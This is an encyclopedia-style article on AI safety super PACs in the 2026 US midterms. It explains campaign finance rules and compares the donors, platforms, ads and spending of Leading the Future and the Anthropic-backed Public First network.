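# AI safety super PACs in the 2026 US midterm elections

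## How outside money enters US elections, and the AI industry campaign of 2025

AI safety super PACs are American political committees that spend money to help candidates who favor legal safeguards on artificial intelligence. The first large ones formed in late 2025 in response to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that AI investors and executives had launched that August to back candidates who prefer light regulation. Both camps spent on the party primaries and on the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI money funded both sides, since the donors to the largest safety group, the Public First network, include the AI company Anthropic.

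The super PAC dates from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own funds on ads urging a candidate's election or defeat. In March, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not limit contributions to a political action committee (PAC) that only buys such ads and gives nothing to candidates. People soon called these committees super PACs. Congress has made few changes to campaign finance law since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

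### Where $1 million can go

Suppose a donor wants to put $1 million behind one candidate for the House in 2026.

The obvious route is a check to the campaign, known as hard money, but it is also the most tightly limited. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports. The primary and the general election count separately, so a campaign offered $1 million can take $7,000 and must turn down the rest. Corporations may not give to candidates at all. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, there has been no cap on one person's total gifts to candidates, so the donor could instead use the $1 million to give the maximum to about 140 of them. Campaigns' regular public reports name everyone who gives more than $200. Gifts of $1,000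 or more that arrive in the last weeks before an election require a notice within 48 hours, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. One advantage of hard money is that broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their most favorable rates, so a campaign's dollar can buy more television than an outside group's.

A super PAC can accept the whole $1 million from a person, a company or a union. It can't give any of it to the candidate, but it can spend all of it on independent expenditures, which are ads, mailings or canvassing that openly support or oppose a candidate and are made without any campaign's involvement. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must disclose this spending within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 on a race. In the last 20 days before the vote, it must disclose spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. The donor's name is disclosed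 more slowly, in the super PAC's next monthly or quarterly report.

That delay matters most in a primary. A super PAC can form, raise money and spend it within a few weeks, before its first donor report is due. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry 2026) describes how Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie in the closing weeks of a Republican primary. Voters could see the committee's name on the ads, but did not know who had funded it when they voted.

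The third route is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a tax-exempt advocacy organization named after a section of the tax code. It too can accept the full $1 million. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, such a group may make lobbying its main activity and may also do some election work, as long as that remains secondary. It generally doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public. Since 2020 it hasn't had to name them on its annual IRS return either (Inside Political Law, 2020), though it must keep their names on file in case the IRS examines it.

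A nonprofit that buys independent expenditures itself must tell the FEC which donors gave $200 or more for that purpose. For years, almost no donors were named under this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) gives the example of Crossroads GPS, a Republican-aligned nonprofit that spent more than $6 million on the 2012 Senate race in Ohio and listed no donors, because an FEC regulation required names only where a donor had paid for the particular ad. A federal judge threw out that regulation in 2018. But a nonprofit can also give the money to a super PAC, which then buys the ads. The super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donor is not named unless somebody chooses to disclose it.

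Dark money is election spending whose original donors the public can't identify. Petry, writing for the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for stricter disclosure, estimates that it reached at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal races, nearly double the previous record. Leading the Future and the Public First network each pair a nonprofit with super PACs, so donors to either can give through the nonprofit, the super PACs, or both.

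### What the ban on coordination forbids

Outside groups may spend without limit only because they are supposed to act independently of candidates' campaigns. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test for whether an ad was coordinated. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. It must be of a certain kind, such as an ad that calls for a candidate's election, or one that names a House candidate and runs in that candidate's district within 90 days of the election. And the payer and the campaign must have had certain kinds of contact. An ad that meets all three conditions counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

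A campaign may not ask an outside group for an ad, agree to the group's suggestion of one, or help decide its content, audience or timing. The group may not base an ad on a substantial discussion with the campaign about the campaign's plans or needs, or use inside information from a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days. A violation does not require a formal agreement.

The rules leave outside groups fairly wide latitude. A group may ask candidates for their policy positions, which lets a single-issue super PAC choose whom to support. It may also use anything a campaign has made public, and campaigns have learned to publish what they want outsiders to know. According to Petry, both leading Democrats in the 2026 Texas Senate primary reportedly posted strategies on their websites that could guide friendly super PACs. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down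 the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The ruling did not loosen the rules for super PACs, because independent expenditures must still be uncoordinated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) notes.

### Why primaries are cheaper

In a general election, most voters know which party they will choose before they see any ads, and the parties and their allies are already advertising heavily. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, turnout is lower, and many voters haven't heard of any of them. The first money spent buys name recognition. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth argues that this money does more than later spending, which has to persuade people who already know the candidates. The post favors Public First's side, but this part of the argument applies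 equally to both networks. Many House districts are also so safe for one party that the primary effectively picks the member of Congress.

There is a limit to this. Once two well-funded groups enter the same primary, the cheap gains run out for both of them.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. The largest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that registered with the FEC in 2023, included the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Fairshake*. Fairshake worked through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. By October 2024 it had put $140 million into dozens of congressional races, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions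 to Deploy* (2024).

Fairshake and its affiliates supported allies and opposed critics in both parties. Its Democratic affiliate spent about $10 million each on Senate candidates Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. The network spent another $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat in California's Senate primary who had voted against the industry's bills. Its biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had long criticized crypto. It spent about $40 million to help Republican Bernie Moreno unseat him.

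The ads almost never mentioned crypto. Those against Porter attacked the candidate's integrity, and those for Moreno focused on family and energy policy. Few people vote on crypto, so ads about it would have wasted money, and the campaign was mainly meant to influence other politicians. A former Coinbase employee told the New Yorker that the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", a remark repeated in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). If the threat is credible, the group doesn't have to spend at all. Fairshake didn't spend in Nevada's Senate race, but both candidates still added pro-crypto language to their websites.

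Fairshake's effect on elections is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. Porter and Brown both lost, and Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in Ohio, but Donald Trump carried the state by about 11 points on the same day. Fairshake also claimed part of the credit for the primary defeats of two House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, after spending $2 million and $1.4 million against them. Other groups were active in the same elections, and Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* charted the races where both Fairshake and the pro-Israel group AIPAC had spent more than $1 million. Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate for 2024, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that the network spread small sums over races its candidates were going to win anyway. White is a persistent critic of the industry, but the objection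 is sound, because a group that backs likely winners can have a high win rate even if its spending has little effect.

The evidence for deterrence is better, and it includes Brown as well as Nevada. Brown softened his position on crypto after his defeat, then ran for the Senate again. In May 2026 Republicans were complaining that Fairshake had not said whether it would oppose his comeback, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). The industry eventually spent $64 million on the race, by White's count, and Brown won.

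### Leading the Future

The AI version, Leading the Future, launched in late August 2025 with an announced $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Conway had also donated to Fairshake, but said in 2024 that he would stop because it supported Moreno. Petry loosely describes one of the network's super PACs as "funded by OpenAI", but the main donors are Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and not the company itself.

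The network's resemblance to Fairshake was deliberate and extended to its staff. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people running the network, had been Fairshake's spokesman and before that an aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, heads a Republican digital firm. Sludge (2025) noted that the plan to combine federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits also followed the crypto industry's approach. The network also divided its work by party as the crypto groups had, with Think Big working in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

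In its launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the politicians who support them. Vlasto and Moffatt also warned of a "patchwork of regulation", meaning state laws, which they wanted federal law to preempt.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that AI companies sell the same product nationwide, and that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might conflict. The effect of preemption depends on whether the federal law also sets a strong national standard to replace the state rules. Critics feared a law that would remove those rules and put nothing in their place, since Congress had passed no general AI safety law of its own. The record of Leading the Future's backers gave critics some reason to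 worry, because Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Fortune. The network says it wants national standards and safeguards. In the fall of 2025 its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws, as reported in Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. The backers also stand to profit from lighter rules, though that doesn't make the argument about fifty sets of rules wrong.

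The network chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir, as its first target. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and to report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the election. The race suited the Fairshake method because the field was crowded and Bores was associated with the kind of state law the network opposed.

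Beating Bores would have changed few votes in Congress. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, White said the larger purpose of such spending, on either side, was to send a message to other candidates. The campaign departed from the crypto model in one respect by attacking the RAISE Act directly in an early ad, which told voters the act would "crush innovation". Later ads turned to immigration and other subjects. By then Bores was already telling voters that the AI industry's opposition was a reason to vote for him.

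## The Public First network and its allies

For about three months, Leading the Future had no comparable rival. In November 2025, as the network released its first ads in Texas and New York, former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, announced a counterweight called Public First, CNN reported. They planned to support candidates from both parties and wanted to raise at least $50 million, according to launch-day coverage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. In the launch statement, which danieleth quotes, Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". Carson spoke of risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

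Carson was already president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that has lobbied Congress for AI safety laws since 2023. Its lobbying spending totals $2.1 million, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The group also helped organize a letter against a federal ban on state AI regulation, which 260 state lawmakers signed (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent). Public First took this bipartisan approach and the dispute over preemption into elections, because a lobbying group can do little for a legislator whose opponents are spending millions of dollars on attack ads.

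In March 2024 Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant, launched an earlier super PAC, Americans for AI Safety. Beall described it to VentureBeat as "to our knowledge, the first AI safety Super PAC". It launched on the same day as a report on AI's national security risks that Beall had co-written for the State Department, and its founders planned a national voter education campaign. Beall said they had secured initial funding and hoped to raise millions of dollars in the following weeks and months. It is unclear what became of the committee. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) does not list it among the groups spending on the 2026 midterms.

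By late 2025, safety donors had gained an opponent. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* quotes Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the new network, as saying that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular" (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). One donor's remark is thin evidence that the PAC motivated others, but the order of events is consistent with it.

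### How the four organizations divide the work

The network consists of a nonprofit and three super PACs.

| Organization | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs public education, policy advocacy and some ads; gives money to the super PACs |
| Public First | Super PAC | Collects donations and passes money to the two party committees |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Buys ads for Democrats; led by Carson |
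| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Buys ads for Republicans, and occasionally against their primary opponents; led by Stewart |

Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile from Molly White's campaign finance project, calls the Public First super PAC the lead committee, but the super PAC buys no ads itself. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed that it had raised $4.9 million by the end of September but had made no independent expenditures as of December 2. Instead, it funds the network's other committees. In the first three months of 2026 it sent $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. A donor who wants to help candidates in both parties can therefore give to Public First and let the network decide how to divide the money.

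Having a separate committee for each party also helps with advertising. Ads must name whoever paid for them, and a Republican primary voter may react badly to a group that also funds Democrats. An ad from Defending Our Values avoids that problem. Leading the Future uses American Mission and Think Big for the same purpose.

Public First Action, the nonprofit, can speak more freely about issues than the super PACs, but it faces tighter limits on how much of its work can be electoral. It can advertise for a bill, or praise an officeholder who supports one, without asking anyone to vote. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists it as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election but need not urge a vote for or against that candidate. Anthropic, the nonprofit's largest known donor, says that neither of its two gifts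 may be used to influence any candidate's election, so the super PACs have to draw on other donors.

### The platform

Anthropic (2026) summarized the network's platform when it announced its first gift in February, listing four priorities that it said Public First Action would pursue with politicians of any party.

The first is transparency. Companies that build the most powerful models would have to tell the public more about how they manage the risks. New York's RAISE Act is one such law. Anthropic wants these rules to apply only to developers of the most capable models, so that smaller companies would be exempt.

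The network supports a federal framework for AI but opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Its position is closer to Leading the Future's than the two networks' ads suggest, since both say they want a national standard. Carson told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026) that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Both networks also favor protecting children online.

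The disagreement is mostly about how much regulation Congress must enact before it overrides state laws. The RAISE Act shows how far that kind of question can divide people who nominally support the same law. Before it passed into law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker version, CNBC reported, and still spent about $8 million against Assemblyman Alex Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger one. Public First's condition of "stronger safeguards" is also vague. It doesn't specify which state's law the safeguards must exceed or how to measure their strength, so the network would have considerable room to accept or reject a particular bill.

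The third priority is export controls on AI chips, which limit the sale of the most advanced processors to China and other rivals. This puts the network at odds with the Trump administration, which in late 2025 allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Republicans who side with the network on chips therefore take a small risk by opposing the president.

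The last is regulation of what Anthropic calls the nearest-term high risks, namely biological weapons and cyberattacks made with the help of AI.

The list is moderate, though opponents call the network's supporters "doomers". It includes no call to pause AI development, and most of it would fit into a conventional technology bill. Anthropic asked for more when it announced its second gift, saying that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Those are the donor's proposals, and not every candidate the network supports has necessarily endorsed them.

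### The questionnaire and the choice of candidates

In February 2026 Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. The two state offices matter because governors sign or veto state AI bills and attorneys general often enforce the resulting laws. The group told Axios (*Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*) that it wanted to find out where candidates stood and to make AI a standard campaign topic. Candidates had to state their positions on six subjects.

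Transparency comes first, as it does in the platform. The next two, protecting children and the effects of AI on workers, are not among the four priorities. Most candidates can talk about these more easily than about model evaluations or bioweapons, and their answers can still commit them to something definite. For example, a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require certain companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

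The fourth subject is national security risks, which could cover both chip exports and AI-assisted weapons. The fifth is whistleblower protection. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the network calls on its website for legal protection for people who "expose dangerous activity by AI companies". This supports the transparency plank, because a company's public account of its own safety work is more credible if employees can safely contradict it.

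The sixth question is how federal and state policymakers should share the job of governing AI. It is probably the most useful of the six for telling the two networks' candidates apart. Nearly any candidate can favor protecting children and national security, but one who would override state laws before writing federal rules takes a position that suits Leading the Future.

Less is known about how questionnaire answers affect spending. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, another group in the same elections, planned to use a scorecard of lawmakers' support for President Trump's AI agenda. Unlike a scorecard, a questionnaire can cover candidates with no voting record, but it only collects promises from them.

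The network's early choices suggest that it gives a lot of weight to candidates' records on AI policy. Bores had sponsored a major state AI law. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, had worked to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Blackburn had opposed an effort in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, according to Reuters.

Carson says the purpose is to remove fear. He told candidates, "You don't need to fear that the Death Star is gonna show up", as quoted by NOTUS. In June 2026 he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First reverses Fairshake's logic by offering politicians something like insurance against an industry's attacks.

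The network concentrated much of its money on one race, partly because insurance is only worth having if it pays out. Citation Needed counted $23.3 million in independent expenditures across 14 races, of which $13.2 million went to support Bores, who lost. The network spent about $2.4 million supporting other Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. It spent only about $0.8 million on attacks, all against Republicans.

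In February the network planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races, according to a CNBC story preserved by Longterm Wiki as *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*. By July it had supported candidates in 11 races, and Carson told CNBC that the total would reach 50 to 60 by the end of the midterms.

Some of its advertising went to politicians who didn't need help to win. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project for Republicans who had supported AI safeguards, beginning with more than $7 million in ads. The project featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so featuring him can only have been meant to reward his position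 and advertise it to other Republicans. Donalds was an odder choice, because Axios had reported in February that Leading the Future was putting $5 million behind his run for governor of Florida. Either his views on AI were acceptable to both networks, or each hoped to win over a politician it expected to become more powerful.

### The first ads

The network's first two ad campaigns, both supporting Republicans, began on February 12, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its first gift. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum) reports that the group did not say how much it was spending on either.

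The nonprofit paid for the Blackburn ads, and Defending Our Values paid for the Ricketts ads. Ricketts was seeking reelection to the Senate, the kind of federal race the super PACs exist for. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, and the nonprofit's ads promoted the Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns online platforms' duties toward minors, and her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

The second bill was a surprising one to praise in one of the network's first ads, because it could lead toward preemption of state AI laws. Axios describes it as an attempt to write into law the president's call for a national AI framework, which came in an executive order aimed at those state laws. Supporting the bill is consistent with the network's platform if the bill's own safeguards are strong enough. Besides requiring the layoff reports, it would make data center operators pay the full cost of the energy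 and water infrastructure they need. Whether these obligations would make up for the loss of state safety laws is debatable. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis had both endorsed the bill, which was an advantage for a group trying to reach Republicans.

The Ricketts ads were about keeping AI chips away from China and other adversaries. According to Axios, Defending Our Values had spent roughly $250,000 supporting the senator by the end of March, ahead of a contested primary in May.

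A week after these campaigns began, the Democratic committee put $450,000 toward supporting Bores, a New York candidate. Leading the Future had by then spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

### Ads that mention AI and ads that leave it out

Both of the first campaigns dealt openly with technology policy, unlike Fairshake's ads, which had almost never mentioned crypto. They focused on children and China rather than the catastrophic risks that worry many of the network's donors.

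Leading the Future used both kinds of ad against Bores. After its early attack on the RAISE Act, it accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because of his past job at Palantir, which had worked with the immigration agency. itbb points out in *The Influence Machine* that the network's donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The ad was more likely an attempt to sway Democratic primary voters than a statement of its backers' beliefs.

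The safety side's ads were not always about AI either. Particle News reported during the early primaries that AI-funded PACs were avoiding AI in their ads. The races it named included Public First's in North Carolina and Texas, as well as Leading the Future's.

Leading the Future loses little by not mentioning AI, because it wants lighter regulation than most voters do and benefits when AI stays low among their concerns. Public First has a harder time deciding whether to mention it. Carson told NOTUS that his side had "85% of the public sentiment". That is a campaigner's figure, but the same article cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. Such support is a reason to mention AI, but people who express it in a poll can still vote on prices or immigration, and in a close primary an ad on one of those subjects may win more votes.

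An ad that doesn't mention AI might therefore do more to elect the candidate, while an ad about AI does more to make AI a normal campaign subject, which the network said it wanted when it announced the questionnaire. A group with a limited budget has to trade one goal off against the other. The Blackburn and Ricketts campaigns were a compromise, because child safety and competition with China are AI issues many voters already understood.

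### You Can Push Back and Dream NYC

Other groups outside the network spent on the same side. Gage names two allies, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, which both supported Bores. Gage distinguishes them from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, newer committees that attack candidates to make AI industry money a liability.

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto payments company Ripple, gave the super PAC You Can Push Back all but $1,500 of the $3.5 million it had raised by the end of May 2026, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). By then it had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures and another $1 million on operating costs. Much of the operating money went to consultants, including $350,000 to a firm advising on a field program. The American Prospect describes Larsen as an Anthropic investor. Ripple is also one of the main donors to Fairshake, and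 You Can Push Back opposes a network modeled on Fairshake.

Dream NYC drew on employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, according to Gage. The OpenAI employees' involvement shows that not all of the company's staff shared the politics of its president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reported that a government accountability group was concerned that the committee's ties to the Bores campaign might involve illegal coordination.

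## Who paid, and how the sums compare with the industry's

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026, and another $20 million on July 21. No other known donor on the safety side has given nearly as much. Anthropic barred the group from using the first gift in elections, but the public didn't find out for two months. Much of the press coverage had assumed that the gift would pay for campaign ads, and Birnbaum's story for Bloomberg Government ran under the headline "Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety".

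### The restriction on Anthropic's gifts

Federal law prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether its donation complied with that law. A spokesperson said the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed the restriction. When Anthropic announced the gift in February, it said the money would support public education about AI. But it also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side and said Public First Action was working to fill the gap, which was easy to read as a promise of election money.

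In July, Anthropic (2026) included the restriction in the announcement itself, saying that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The April statement had mentioned only federal elections, but the network also works in races for governor.

The confusion probably helped Public First, because a group that offers politicians protection gains from looking rich, whether or not it can spend the money on their races. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a fast-growing AI company made the group look like a credible match for Leading the Future and led people to expect many more millions. Once the restriction was public, Transformer suggested that the network might be a "paper tiger". That was too pessimistic, since other donors had supplied more than $24 million for its super PACs by the end of September.

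Anthropic's money can still pay for lobbying, polling, events and advertising about AI policy, and some ads of that kind look a lot like campaign ads. In one ad, Public First Action told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call his office in support of AI safeguards. It didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the ad doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the IRS definition. But Anthropic words its restriction in terms of influencing elections, which is broader than asking for votes. If Anthropic's money paid for an ad like this one, whether that broke the restriction would depend on how strictly Anthropic and Public First Action read "influence".

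Although the restriction on Anthropic's gifts keeps its own money out of candidate ads, the gifts still help the network's election work indirectly. When Anthropic covers Public First Action's staff, research and public education, more of the other donors' money is left for super PACs. The gifts also raise the amount the group can spend on elections under tax rules, which require election work to stay secondary. Lawyers have typically taken this to mean less than half of a group's spending, so a nonprofit that spends $40 million on education could spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections. Transformer cautioned that Public First Action might have to stay well below half in practice.

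### The donors behind the super PACs

On June 30, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February, so if the total is right, about $60 million must have come from other donors. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to at least $100 million.

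Outsiders can't check these figures, because the nonprofit does not publish its donors. Carson told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. In February, he had told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked in April whether the nonprofit or the super PACs had raised that money, and how much of it could go to elections, a spokesperson did not answer.

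Super PACs have to name their donors, and most of the individuals who gave large sums work at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May. Four others at Anthropic gave in June: Peter Lofgren about $1 million, Shauna Kravec about $500,000, Jan Leike about $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph about $250,000. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Two more people, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, gave $5,000 each. These eight people supplied all but $250 of the $3.4 million that Public First raised from April through June, according to its report to the FEC. Anthropic employees gave 93% of the total.

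The biggest individual donor from outside the AI companies was Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, who gave $500,000 earlier in the year. Leike gave a further $100,000 to each of the network's party committees, for $600,000 in all. He led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May and had earlier left OpenAI, concerned that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Five of the large gifts arrived between June 8 and June 11. On June 12, according to Transformer's tracker, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was supporting Bores in a primary later that month. The donors very likely had that race in mind. On July 15, after New Yorkers had voted, Public First filed the report naming the donors.

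Individuals nonetheless supplied only a small part of the super PACs' money. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). The nonprofit also supplied $7.9 million of the Republican committee's $8.4 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The nonprofit gave another $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

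Those transfers add up to $24.3 million, roughly four-fifths of the about $29.7 million the three super PACs had taken in, excluding transfers among themselves. The public can't identify the donors who gave that money through the nonprofit, an arrangement that even some sympathetic observers have criticized. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's restriction, none of the $24.3 million was Anthropic's.

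### Is Anthropic the chief funder?

Several trackers and reports treat the network as Anthropic's. Citation Needed describes it as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic," and its October figures list $7.5 million in contributions from an AI company, far more than the $3.15 million it lists from Anthropic's employees. The $7.5 million matches a series of transfers dated December 2025 to April 2026, which total $7.55 million and appear to be the nonprofit's payments to its super PACs. Citation Needed therefore seems to count the nonprofit's money as Anthropic's, which the restriction should rule out.

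*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), another tracker, labels the network's spending "Public First / Anthropic". It labels the other side's spending just as loosely, naming OpenAI and Palantir, although the donors were OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the companies and individuals that have given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". That description is hard to reconcile with the terms of Anthropic's gifts, though the center is right that the company gave the money to a group with election arms.

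Other sources have been more careful about where the money came from. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in the spring that Anthropic's gift could not be the source of the super PACs' spending, and that nobody had disclosed the actual source. The *Anthropic* page of Transformer's campaign finance tracker lists the company's $40 million to the nonprofit separately from the $5.29 million that its employees gave to committees and campaigns.

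Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action. Its employees are the largest identifiable group of donors to the super PACs, but they gave only about $3.4 million of the $29.7 million. The unnamed donors to the nonprofit gave far more. Public records don't show whether any of them also work at Anthropic.

### Employees' gifts to candidates

AI company employees also gave hard money to candidates' campaigns. Anthropic's employees made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to an analysis of FEC data in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. The median donor gave $6,500 in total, and the three biggest gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000. OpenAI's employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of their largest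 donors appeared to work in safety-related areas.

These figures are approximate because donors report their own employers. The filings listed one person as an OpenAI employee for $17,500 of gifts, all made after that person moved to Anthropic in 2024. The count also leaves out donors below the $200 reporting threshold.

The two candidates who received the most money from Anthropic employees had both written state AI laws. By the end of March, Alex Bores had received $186,000 and Scott Wiener more than $110,000. Wiener, a California state legislator who was running for a House seat in San Francisco, led the effort to pass the state's AI transparency law, SB 53. Transformer's later figures are $263,000 for Bores, $202,000 for Wiener and $192,000 for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic House candidate in Colorado.

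Transformer attributes the scale of this giving partly to very high pay and partly to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they expect to do the most good. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens. Employees of Google and SpaceX gave millions in hard money in 2024, but those companies are much larger, and their employees' gifts were less focused on regulating their own industry.

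A dollar given to a campaign can do more than a dollar given to a super PAC, mainly because the candidate controls it. The campaign can spend it on staff, rallies or whichever message it has found to work. A super PAC can't ask the campaign which of these it needs. Candidates also pay less for television time. Brendan Steinhauser, a co-founder of the 2024 super PAC Americans for AI Safety, told Transformer that candidates typically want their campaigns fully funded first and outside support second. An outside group can also embarrass the candidate it supports, and the candidate can't stop it. Public First's support for Bores, for example, let opponents accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

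Super PACs also have overhead costs. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had spent $23.1 million by October 14, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Its independent expenditures had reached only $18.8 million by December 1, so at least $4.3 million went to something else. The same calculation for Jobs and Democracy PAC gives at least $1.6 million out of $20.1 million. Some of this money may have gone to other committees rather than to overhead.

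"Secret weapon" still seems too strong a description, at least in the Bores race. Suppose a dollar in the campaign's hands was worth five dollars of outside advertising, which is a generous assumption. The $263,000 from Anthropic's employees would then have been worth about $1.3 million, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him. Direct gifts probably matter more in races that super PACs ignore, where a few dozen people giving the maximum can pay for much of a campaign's early staff. (Transformer discloses that its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose own employees gave to Bores or Wiener, but the underlying data are public.)

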